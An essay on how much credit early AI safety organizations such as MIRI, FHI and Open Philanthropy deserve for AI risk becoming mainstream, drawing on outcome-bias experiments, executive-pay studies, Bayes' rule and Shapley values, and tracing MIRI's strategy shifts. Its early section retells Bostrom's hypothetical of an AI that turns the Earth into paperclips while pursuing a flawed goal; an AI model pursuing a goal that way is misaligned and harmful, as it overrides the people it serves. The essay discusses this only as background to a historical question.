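# How much credit early AI safety strategy deserves for AI risk becoming mainstream

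## The claim that events proved the early strategists right

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, above all the risk that people lose control of systems more capable than they are. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the field was small, and three organizations set much of its direction: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Within a year of the release, governments and leading computer scientists were discussing dangers that people at these organizations had been describing for up to two decades. Many observers have since concluded that the early strategists, the people who set direction at the three organizations before ChatGPT, were right. This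 vindication claim leaves open how much of the field's present attention, respect, money and policy influence came from their choices, and how much came from progress in AI and luck.

### A short history

The idea of a machine that turns on its makers is much older than the field of AI safety. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* starts with the golem stories of the seventeenth century and runs through *Frankenstein* (1818) to *The Terminator* (1984). Among scientists, Norbert Wiener wrote about the problem in 1960, and I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

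In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and only later turned to reducing the danger from unfriendly ones. FHI opened in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Open Philanthropy, an offshoot of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. By then the field had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) describes effective altruism's growth from a small project of Oxford academics, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, into one of the largest philanthropic movements in the world.

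An example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shows what the early strategists feared. A factory's owners give an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then large parts of the universe into paperclips. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) explains that the danger comes from the intense pursuit of a precise but flawed goal. The system has no malice toward anyone and need not misunderstand what people want.

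Their report also shows how marginal the subject was in 2015. MIRI had taken in $1,237,557 the year before, and FHI's budget was about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, for research grants. Hardly anyone with real expertise in machine learning worked on the problem. Prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter asking for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, but the GiveWell staff could not tell whether the signers had loss of control in mind.

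Timelines Wiki dates the "mainstreaming" of AI safety to 2013–2022, when Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman took up the subject, so it was already somewhat known before ChatGPT. The response after ChatGPT was much larger. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute prompted calls for a pause in AI development, the US government issued an executive order on AI, Britain and the United States moved to set up AI safety institutes, and 28 countries signed a declaration at the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

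### Alexander's list

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what its makers could have known at the time. Psychologists have reproduced it in experiments. It would be easy to judge early AI safety strategy this way, by inferring that two institutes with budgets of about a million dollars each must have approached their subject well because it later became the topic of an international summit.

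A year after ChatGPT's release, the blogger Scott Alexander made an ambitious version of the vindication claim in his essay *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). He was answering people who thought the movement had produced nothing but scandals. Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto billionaire allied with the movement, had turned out to be a swindler, and in the month the essay appeared, board members with ties to the movement had tried and failed to remove Altman as head of OpenAI. Alexander responded with a list of the movement's accomplishments, starting with global health (about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria), then animal welfare, then AI, which has eleven entries.

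Alexander makes the vindication claim in one of the eleven entries, writing that effective altruists "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing" until Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Gates, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of others endorsed it and urged policymakers to take it seriously. In other entries, he credits the movement with developing RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs), gaining two seats on OpenAI's board, helping to found the AI company Anthropic, and helping to create the British government's AI taskforce. In the last entry, he says the movement "won the PR war", citing a poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that mitigating extinction risk from AI should be a global priority.

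Alexander says his list includes anything that effective altruists either funded or did themselves. He also admits to "slightly conflating" three groups: effective altruists, the rationalists (a community formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well) and people who expect AI to end in disaster. He is therefore crediting a large, loosely defined group, of which the early strategists were a small part.

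The rule's more serious problem is that it ignores what would have happened otherwise. Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action, and knowing who paid and who worked isn't enough to calculate it. Alexander's malaria figure does include this comparison. He relies on GiveWell's estimate that one of the charities prevents a death for about $5,000, and a prevented death is by definition one that would otherwise have occurred. Even for caged hens, he gives the movement only half credit, because some of the groups that campaigned for them had no connection with it. The sentence about founding a field includes neither kind of adjustment. Alexander doesn't estimate there when researchers such as Hinton and Bengio would have begun to worry without effective altruism, or divide the credit between the movement and the language models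 that were by then widely used. The poll fits even the permissive rule badly. American voters had lived through most of a year of news about ChatGPT when they answered it, and a single figure from late 2023 cannot separate the effect of that news from the effect of advocacy.

Alexander's list of what the movement has done is a fair reply to the charge that it has done nothing, but it is weak evidence that the movement's strategy was sound. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, he points out that the Bankman-Fried affair and the OpenAI board affair seem to teach opposite lessons about when to denounce a powerful executive. He argues that people don't gain practical judgment by revising their views as hard as they can after a single failure, and the same argument should apply to a single success.

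The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a different objection in a reply to Alexander on December 1, 2023. Alexander had written that he was not sure the movement's blunders canceled out the good of saving even one life. Lifland calculated that 200,000 lives are about 0.0025% of the people now alive, so saving them is worth as much as cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, without giving any weight to future generations. The attempt to fire Altman could easily have changed the risk by more than that, and nobody yet knew in which direction. Lifland noted that many of the movement's most engaged members rank AI risk above every other cause, so Alexander's comparison fails by their own priorities.

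Lifland complained that Alexander hardly tried to compare the sizes of the AI entries in his list of accomplishments or to show that they had done more good than harm. Safety researchers disagree about whether RLHF was beneficial. Alexander also lists the seats on OpenAI's board as an accomplishment, although a few paragraphs later he treats the way their holders used them as a blunder. Lifland still thought it more likely than not that the movement had been good for the world, and objected only that the essay doesn't establish this. He later noted that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which addressed some of the criticism, but the essay still includes the AI entries and the counting rule.

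Another reader in the same discussion did raise the counterfactual that, without effective altruism, many people would still have given to good causes, perhaps through a movement devoted to global health alone. Someone replied that this objection is relatively weak for AI safety, where the movement's contribution was very distinct. They thought it matters much more for the movement's scandals, such as the mistreatment of interns, because they knew of no serious evidence that scandals were more frequent in the movement than one would expect. The point about AI safety is reasonable for 2015, when few other people were doing the work, but not for 2023, when a great many people had a new reason to start.

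### Matthews's reversal

The journalist Dylan Matthews reached a narrower version of the claim as a critic of effective altruism's focus on AI. In the summer of 2015 he attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's offices in Mountain View, where Bostrom, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed AI on the main panel. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, Matthews (2015) admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming but worried that AI was crowding it out. He wrote that computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research, and that several people at the conference told him global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

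Matthews objected to the reasoning as well as the priorities. In a passage that Ball (2021) reproduces in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, attendees tell Matthews that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk beats poverty relief, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Matthews replied that this logic could justify almost anything. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a response from several people in the movement, politely called his article well worth reading. Matthews remembers that most effective altruists he knew thought it was very bad.

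Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) finds it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He thinks his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and upend economic and political life. The people he met in 2015 were all open to that possibility, but they disagreed about the dangers of AI, as they still do, and he does not blame himself for failing to adopt any one of their views.

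He traces the dismissal to two habits of thought. First, he took the silence of mainstream institutions as evidence against the danger. He had assumed that if it were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing, and neither was happening. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he supposed, or have less reason to attempt it. Second, he disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine able to outwit people required too many leaps of imagination.

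Matthews therefore trusts this community "much, much more" than he did, and part of his evidence comes from recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the same milieu, made predictions about AI in 2025 that turned out very accurate. Their main mistake was underestimating AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which many readers thought extreme, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion.

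This testimony deserves weight because it runs against his earlier published opinion, though he discloses that he works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, which readers should keep in mind. His argument is uneven, but his point about institutional silence does bear on the quality of the decisions, because it concerns what a sensible person could have inferred in 2015. The silence of mainstream computer scientists would have been strong evidence against the concern if they had looked into it and found nothing, but weak evidence if they had mostly not looked. GiveWell staff made much the same observation at the time.

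Other parts of the argument rely on the outcome. Matthews recalls meeting Chris Olah, who later more or less founded mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside) and cofounded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who later founded the safety laboratory Redwood Research. He writes that they made a heavy personal bet, which he thought was a bad one, and that it "paid off". Bad bets sometimes succeed, so the outcome does not show that he misjudged the odds. There is also a selection effect, because Matthews says he does not remember everyone he talked to that weekend, and the people he does remember later became prominent. None of the three was setting strategy for MIRI, FHI or Open Philanthropy in 2015, when Olah worked at Google, Askell was writing a doctoral thesis in philosophy, and Shlegeris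 was a software engineer at PayPal. The forecasts by Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner all date from after ChatGPT, when evidence was far easier to find. They are a good reason to listen to those forecasters now, but they are weak evidence about the choices other people made between 2000 and 2022.

### Films, language models and the public

Matthews posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on April 15, 2026. One reader, who professed not to know what the field does, had thought AI was a "nothingburger" and now accepted that the safety community had been right about its trajectory, but disputed nearly everything else. The reader doubted that the community was needed to spread the idea, citing *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), and suggested that the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements about AI once they saw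 what language models could do. The reader also argued that companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway, because customers do not want a black box, and that the Australian government's interest in an AI safety institute seemed to owe more to deepfakes and lost jobs than to extinction.

The answers were of mixed quality. A former global-health researcher listed what effective altruism had brought about, including more and better-staffed government safety institutes, independent bodies that evaluate AI models, training programs for new researchers, and a good deal of policy advocacy. The researcher conceded that some of these would have come about anyway, but said that others would not, and that "happening earlier is still better". That last point is a claim to speed-up credit, meaning credit for bringing forward something that would have happened anyway. It is more modest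 than a claim to have founded the field and brought it to its present standing. A third participant observed that the list did not answer the skeptic, who had asked what would have happened without the movement. The defender largely accepted this and fell back on an overall impression that the movement had visibly influenced many important places. In a similar misunderstanding over interpretability, one side pointed to the field's progress while the other was asking whether it would have started later without the safety community.

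The skeptic's argument is strong on where the idea came from, and the older history supports it, since Wiener and Good were respected scientists who wrote decades before MIRI existed. But it does not fully explain how a field gains standing. Audiences had known *The Terminator* for thirty years by 2015, and the subject still supported only a few small institutes. Familiarity with a story about killer robots did not produce research programs, grants or civil servants who knew whom to call. However, the chronology also weakens the early strategists' claim. MIRI had been making its case for more than two decades when ChatGPT appeared, and government action on the scale of 2023 came only afterward. That timing suggests that capability progress (improvement in what AI systems can do) set off the surge. It does not show who shaped the response, and trained people with ready proposals may have had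 a large influence on that.

### Four claims in one

"They were right" can mean that the early strategists' forecast was correct, that their decisions were good, that those decisions caused the field's later standing, or that this standing is good. Each can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The forecast has the best support. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 and found its predictions "frighteningly accurate". But the forecast combines two predictions. The first, that AI would become very capable within decades, has held up well enough to convert skeptics such as Matthews. The second, that such AI would threaten human survival, remains in dispute. A forecast can also come true even if there was little evidence for it at the time. Schubert (2026), in *The tables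 have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that it is no longer cautious to assume human-level AI is far off, but allows that it may have been ten or even five years ago. If it was, some of the people who were wrong in 2015 were reasoning sensibly.

A correct forecast does not show that the decision based on it was good. In 2000, MIRI's founders expected machines of superhuman intelligence and concluded that they should build one. Later, with much the same expectation, the institute focused on warnings and safety research. The arrival of powerful AI cannot vindicate both plans. Judging either one requires comparing it with what else the founders could have done with the same money and people, given what they knew.

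Whether the early efforts caused AI risk to become mainstream is a further question. In a 2015 GiveWell report, before Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a priority, its staff described a substantial risk that others would do the most important work once the dangers became "more imminent and comprehensible", which would make the early efforts redundant or inefficient. They gave reasons to go ahead anyway, which were that AI might arrive sooner than expected, a mature research field takes years to grow, and whoever shapes a field early may affect it for decades. Those reasons could have made the grants a good decision even if the efforts later proved redundant. The skeptic on the forum was in effect saying that the efforts did prove redundant.

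Whether the outcome is good depends on what one counts as the outcome. Two readers of Alexander's essay counted how many of its eleven AI entries recorded effective altruists gaining power or influence, as opposed to doing something useful with it. One counted three. The other counted eight, including the founding of the field, and remarked that anyone who doubted that the movement used its influence well would put the same entries under "concern". A participant in the discussion of Matthews's essay suggested that early safety thinking may have made the race to build advanced AI start sooner and run faster by drawing the founders of the leading companies to the subject, but had not looked into the history and did not claim to know. If the suggestion is right, evidence that the early strategists changed events makes their record look worse.

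## How to tell a good decision from a lucky one

Outcome bias makes it easy to confuse the four claims contained in "they were right". Psychologists have measured this bias in experiments, and economists have measured how much companies pay executives for luck.

### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave the physician 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although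 the odds were the same. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the successes scored 0.70 points higher.

The researchers asked eight of the students afterward whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had favored the successes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed the bias.

A reader of a medical story might suspect that the physician knew something the story left out, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple gambles and told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel settled each one. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure $200 instead, the gamble's outcome still affected his rating, which was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won. People who declined to work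 on AI safety in 2015 face the same kind of judgment now, because everyone has seen how the option they passed up turned out.

In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that another student was choosing for them between an ordinary deck of cards and one with an unknown mix of red and black. A red card would win each of them $20. In one condition the other student tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was short of red ones, and made less sense after a red card. But participants put more trust in the student who won both times, and had therefore made the worse choice, than in the one who lost both times. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and only one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12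 less.

Baron and Hershey thought a result might draw attention to the arguments that pointed toward it. For example, a death on the operating table makes the risk of surgery more prominent. They found signs of this in some of their cases but not others, so this shift in attention can explain only part of the effect.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the surgery succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had, both large effects for psychology. Among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count, the averages were still 1.71 for successes and 0.96 for failures.

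Participants also held the decision-maker more responsible for a success (6.01 out of 7) than for a failure (5.51). Aiyer and colleagues had predicted the opposite. If the same holds outside the laboratory, people will overrate both the early strategists' decisions and their part in the result.

The replication used only one medical scenario, and participants had to confirm whether the operation had succeeded before they rated the decision, which may have drawn more attention to the outcome. No group rated the decision without hearing the result, so the experiment cannot separate extra praise for success from extra blame for failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants said outcomes should count, so some of them may not have been making a mistake by their own standards.

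Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch) found that outcome and hindsight effects on the evaluation of a decision were independent, so someone who resists one may still be subject to the other. Hindsight bias can raise or lower the credit given to the early strategists. If rapid AI progress now seems to have been obvious, preparing for it looks sensible, but having predicted it looks less impressive.

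### Paying for luck

Luck is easier to subtract from a result when it can be measured. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) used the price of crude oil as their measure, because it moves profits across the oil industry and no American chief executive controls it. At the end of 1985, for example, the price fell sharply because Saudi Arabia had decided to produce more.

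They wrote a firm's performance as

performance = *a* + *δo* + *u*

where *a* is what the executive does, *o* is luck that shareholders can observe (here the oil price), *δ* is how strongly that luck moves the firm, and *u* is luck that nobody can observe. In the simplest theory of executive pay, shareholders subtract *δo* and pay for the rest. The executive cannot change the oil price, so rewarding her for it gives her no reason to work harder and only makes her income less predictable.

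To see whether boards did this, Bertrand and Mullainathan first used the oil price to predict each firm's performance, which isolated the changes that came from luck. They then measured how pay responded to those changes. If boards had filtered out luck, pay would not have responded.

Bertrand and Mullainathan applied the method to data on the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. When shareholder wealth rose by 1% for any reason, the chief executive's pay rose by about 0.38%. When it rose by 1% because of the oil price, pay rose by about 0.35%. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17, but it makes it unlikely that boards excluded luck when they set pay. They found a similar pattern in a sample of 792 large corporations, using exchange rates and the average performance of each industry as measures of luck.

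Pay in the oil industry may also have responded more to rises in the oil price than to falls. Average pay moved in the same direction as the price in 12 of 17 years. In the other five, pay rose even though the price fell.

Progress in AI capabilities can help a group regardless of its strategy, just as a rising oil price can help an oil company regardless of its management. After ChatGPT, governments and the public paid more attention to AI in general, including deepfakes and lost jobs. A group that had spent years writing about the dangers of AI would probably have gained some standing from this even if its strategy was bad.

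Defenders of the early strategists can reply that the strategists foresaw the rise in interest and prepared for it. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered the same defense for an oil executive who understood Middle Eastern politics, foresaw a price rise and searched for new wells in advance. They agreed that shareholders should reward such an executive for doing better than other oil firms, but their estimates measured what the average firm paid its executive for an average response. By the same reasoning, the early strategists deserve credit for whatever their preparation gained them beyond what the general rise in interest gave everyone concerned with AI.

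That gain is much harder to measure for AI safety. Bertrand and Mullainathan studied dozens of firms over 18 years in which the oil price both rose and fell. AI safety has had one very large surge of attention and a handful of organizations. The early field may also have affected capability progress, whereas no American executive set the oil price. If it did, subtracting all the effects of capability progress would remove some of the early field's own effects, good and bad.

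Later work on the oil industry gives another reason for care. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) studied 78 oil and gas companies from 1992 to 2016. A 1% rise in a company's value was associated with a 0.29% rise in executive pay overall, and a 0.19% rise when the oil price had caused the gain. Davis and Hausman could not rule out that the two responses were equal. They noted that the extra pay might be partly justified, since companies want to produce more when oil is expensive and may need more work from their executives. Controlling for the number of employees and capital spending reduced the response to oil-driven gains from 0.19% to 0.13%. They could not clearly tell whether executives were taking advantage of weak boards or the pay served shareholders.

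Advances in AI capabilities made expertise in AI safety more useful, so governments had good reason to consult the people who had it, even if those people had done nothing to create the demand. They may therefore deserve their new standing, but that doesn't show that their strategy was good.

Mistaking luck for skill can also lead to bad decisions later. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied how NBA coaches changed strategy between games, using data from over 20,000 games, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Narrow wins and losses make a useful comparison because a team that wins by a point has played about as well as one that loses by a point. Coaches were still more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was expected or had causes outside the team's control. Lefgren and colleagues had reported the same tendency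 among professional football coaches in a 2011 working paper.

The three economists estimated from a model that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, according to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*. Coaches also reacted too little to close wins, particularly in games they had expected to win easily. An AI safety organization that counts the events of 2023 as a win may similarly keep a strategy it would have reexamined after a disappointment.

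### When an outcome is evidence

Outcomes are still useful in judging decisions. Baron and Hershey noted that a result can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. An outsider who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly. People can also learn about the world from the results of a series of similar decisions, as a player learns about the mix in an unfamiliar deck by drawing a few cards. The bias arises when someone judging a decision already has all the information the decision-maker had and still lets the result change their judgment.

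Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, later asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its result. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a paper also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they argued that many studies had shown people judging decisions by outcomes but had not established that this was a bias. Lipshitz replied that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that good strategies lead to success, this strategy led to success, and therefore it was good.

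As a matter of strict logic the inference fails, because poor strategies sometimes succeed too. As a matter of probability it can be sound, and its strength depends on how often poor strategies succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

P(good | attention) = P(attention | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(attention | good) × P(good) + P(attention | poor) × P(poor)]

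P(good) is the estimated probability that the early strategy was good before learning that AI risk had become mainstream, and P(good | attention) is the estimate after learning it.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out 50% confident that the strategy was good. They think mainstream attention had a 90% chance of arriving under a good strategy and an 80% chance under a poor one, because powerful AI would have made people worry either way. The formula gives 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, so the outcome hardly changes their mind. If they instead think attention had only a 30% chance of arriving under a poor strategy, the formula gives 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

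The two people in this example agree about what happened and how well a good strategy would have done, but not about how much attention AI risk would have received under a poor strategy. That disagreement is mostly about the influence of capability progress. Their starting points also matter. Someone who began at 20% would end at 22% with the first set of numbers and 43% with the second.

Success can even be evidence that a strategy was poor. An organization might win attention through exaggerated warnings that later damage its credibility. If such a poor strategy had a 95% chance of producing mainstream attention and a good one had a 90% chance, someone who initially considered the two equally likely would have reason to revise that estimate after seeing the attention. The probability that the strategy was good would fall from 50% to about 49%.

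More specific outcomes are usually better evidence of an organization's influence than a general rise in public concern. If a government adopted a measure that an early organization had drafted years before and nobody else had proposed, news about ChatGPT alone would be unlikely to explain it.

### Dividing the credit

Even a clearly good strategy may have contributed only a little to what followed. The usual measure of its contribution is counterfactual credit.

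Much of the credit early strategists might deserve is for making things happen sooner. Suppose a safety institute does 10 units of good a year and, without the early field, the government would have opened an identical one two years later. The early field then deserves credit for about 20 units, however long the institute lasts. The total changes if some years matter more than others. Two extra years of experience could matter a great deal if they came just before dangerous systems arrived, which is close to the reason GiveWell staff gave in 2015 for starting early.

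When an event has several causes, their counterfactual credit may not add up to 100%. Suppose a campaign by researchers and the news about ChatGPT were each enough to make a prime minister call a summit. Philosophers call such an event overdetermined. Removing either cause would not have prevented the summit, so each gets zero counterfactual credit, and nobody seems to have brought it about. If the summit instead needed both causes, each gets full credit, for a total of 200%.

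Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that the Shapley value handles such cases better, though he admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups share what they produce together. Each contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining the group, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time. In both versions of the summit example, each cause gets half the credit.

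The EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains that the shares always add up to the total, and that contributors who add the same amount get the same credit. The first property prevents double counting, which is a real danger when a research institute, its funder and an advocacy group each claim full credit for the same success.

An invented example shows how the two methods apply to AI safety. Suppose the early field's preparation (its ideas, trained people and organizations) would have given AI safety 10 units of standing without any capability progress. Capability progress alone would have given it 60, and the two together gave it 100. The two contributors can be added in either order.

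| Order of joining | Added by preparation | Added by capability progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preparation first | 10 | 90 |
| Capability progress first | 40 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 75 |

A contributor's counterfactual credit is what it adds when it joins last. Preparation gets 40 and capability progress gets 90, which makes 130 units of credit for 100 units of standing. The total is 30 too high because the counterfactual method counts twice the 30 units of standing that exist only because both were present. The Shapley method splits those 30 units equally, so preparation gets 25 and capability progress gets 75, for a total of 100.

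The two figures for preparation, 40 and 25, are both correct, but they measure different things. Without the early field, AI safety would have had 40 fewer units of standing. If the two contributors have to share the credit for all 100 units, the early field's fair share is 25. That share depends on splitting the extra 30 units equally, which is a rule for sharing that no historical evidence could confirm or refute.

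The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose capability progress is listed as two contributors, better chips and better algorithms, and neither has any effect without the other. Preparation's share then drops from 25 to 20, and chips and algorithms get 40 each, even though the history is the same. Any precise-looking percentage for the early strategists should therefore come with the list of contributors and the reasons for choosing it.

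Critics add that using the Shapley value to choose what to do next can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a donor can help pay for one of two programs. The first will save three lives, and another donor will almost certainly fund it in full if needed. The second will save one life, and nobody else will support it. Splitting credit for the first program equally would give the donor credit for one and a half lives, compared with one life for the second. But choosing the first would save three people in total, while choosing the second would save four, because the other donor would still fund the first. Counterfactuals are the better guide for making a decision, and Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterward.

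Neither number measures the quality of the decision, because the early strategists did not know when capabilities would advance. Suppose a funder in 2015 estimated a 30% chance that this would happen in time to matter. With the invented figures above, the expected gain from preparing was 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 units. If the same money could have bought 25 equally valuable units elsewhere, preparing for AI was the worse choice, and its later contribution of 40 was good luck. If 80% had been a reasonable estimate, the expected gain would have been 34 units and preparing would have been the better choice. Whether the decision was good therefore depends on what probability the evidence supported in 2015, which cannot be determined from the events of 2023 alone.

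### What to ask about each case

Assessing an early choice requires knowing what the people who made it expected, what happened, how the choice contributed, and what would probably have happened without it. These questions apply to MIRI's warnings, FHI's work, Open Philanthropy's grants and the early field's part in building modern AI systems, as well as to leading researchers' later changes of mind and the response of governments and the public.

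The best evidence of what people expected is what they wrote at the time, because people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to what happened than they were. Those documents may also show how else they could have used the money and staff. A funder that practiced hits-based giving, accepting many failures in the hope of a few large successes, would have expected most of its grants to disappoint, so a fair assessment has to consider its failures along with its successes.

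An account of what happened should include dates, costs and damage as well as achievements. Dates help to show whether and how early work influenced later events. For example, a researcher may have changed his mind after reading a particular book, or an official may have hired people trained with money from an early grant. If nobody can point to such a link, the fact that early warnings came before public concern is weak evidence that they caused it.

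The hardest question is what would have happened without the early field, and the answer will usually be a range. The most useful evidence comes from people and governments that had little contact with the field. If they reached the same conclusions at about the same time, the field probably made little difference. If they reached them later, the delay roughly shows how much time the field saved.

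## MIRI's early warnings and its changes of strategy

MIRI took up the dangers of advanced AI before FHI or Open Philanthropy existed, so it has the best claim to being early. It is less clear that its strategy produced the attention AI risk received in 2023, because for most of its history MIRI was not trying to reach the general public, and for a few years it kept its research private.

### From building AI to calling for a halt

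Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute, originally called the Singularity Institute, first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky also feared nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms). In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) quotes an essay Yudkowsky last revised around 1999, which guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Yudkowsky thought that somebody was virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to come first.

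In 2001 the institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and it was designing a programming language, Flare, to build it. The public had almost no role in this plan, which needed donations and a handful of exceptional programmers. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still telling potential recruits that the project's few members would have to be brilliant.

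Around 2003 he decided that he had been completely wrong about intelligence and morality, and the institute turned to the problem of making a system more capable than people pursue goals that people would endorse. He called this the Friendly AI problem, and researchers now call it the alignment problem. The institute kept the idea of building the system itself for some time. One longtime participant in its discussions dates the plan for a small team to build a self-improving Friendly AI to around 2013, and found no clear retraction until much later. A defender replied that the plan began with solving the theory, so failure would do little harm.

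From about 2006 to 2012, the institute's main work was building communities of people who reasoned well and cared about threats to humanity's survival. The most important formed around LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on how to think. Yudkowsky was looking for people who could help with the problem, and any fame was a by-product. After the institute became MIRI in 2013, it concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical research into how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and tried to help the young field beyond the institute get a good start. It wanted attention from researchers at this stage, and Bourgon writes that its outreach before 2023 went mostly to people who might do technical work themselves.

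MIRI began a more engineering-heavy research program in 2017, and from 2018 it kept most of the new results private. Its staff worried that their insights would help companies build more capable AI and that publicity would attract more investment to the race, so the institute avoided attention during these years. Whatever their scientific value, the unpublished results cannot have persuaded Hinton or the British government to take AI risk seriously.

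In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for better plans and debating with others in the field. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out through hard work alone.

In 2023 MIRI made mainstream attention a goal, as a means of getting governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, called policy change and broad public communication the new top priority. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said more bluntly that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless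 governments jointly suspended frontier research.

Bourgon gives several reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive than expected, and to him the public statements by Hinton and Bengio "seemed pivotal". Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a closed forum in the US Senate by asking the guests, including Bourgon, for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI would lead to disaster. Bourgon writes that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the beginning of the year.

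This account is unusually candid for an organization that could gain from claiming foresight, and it counts against the vindication claim, because MIRI changed its plan in response to a surge of attention in 2023 that it had not planned for. MIRI did add to the attention once it had started. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. But it appeared four months after ChatGPT's release, and nobody can say how many people would have read it a year earlier.

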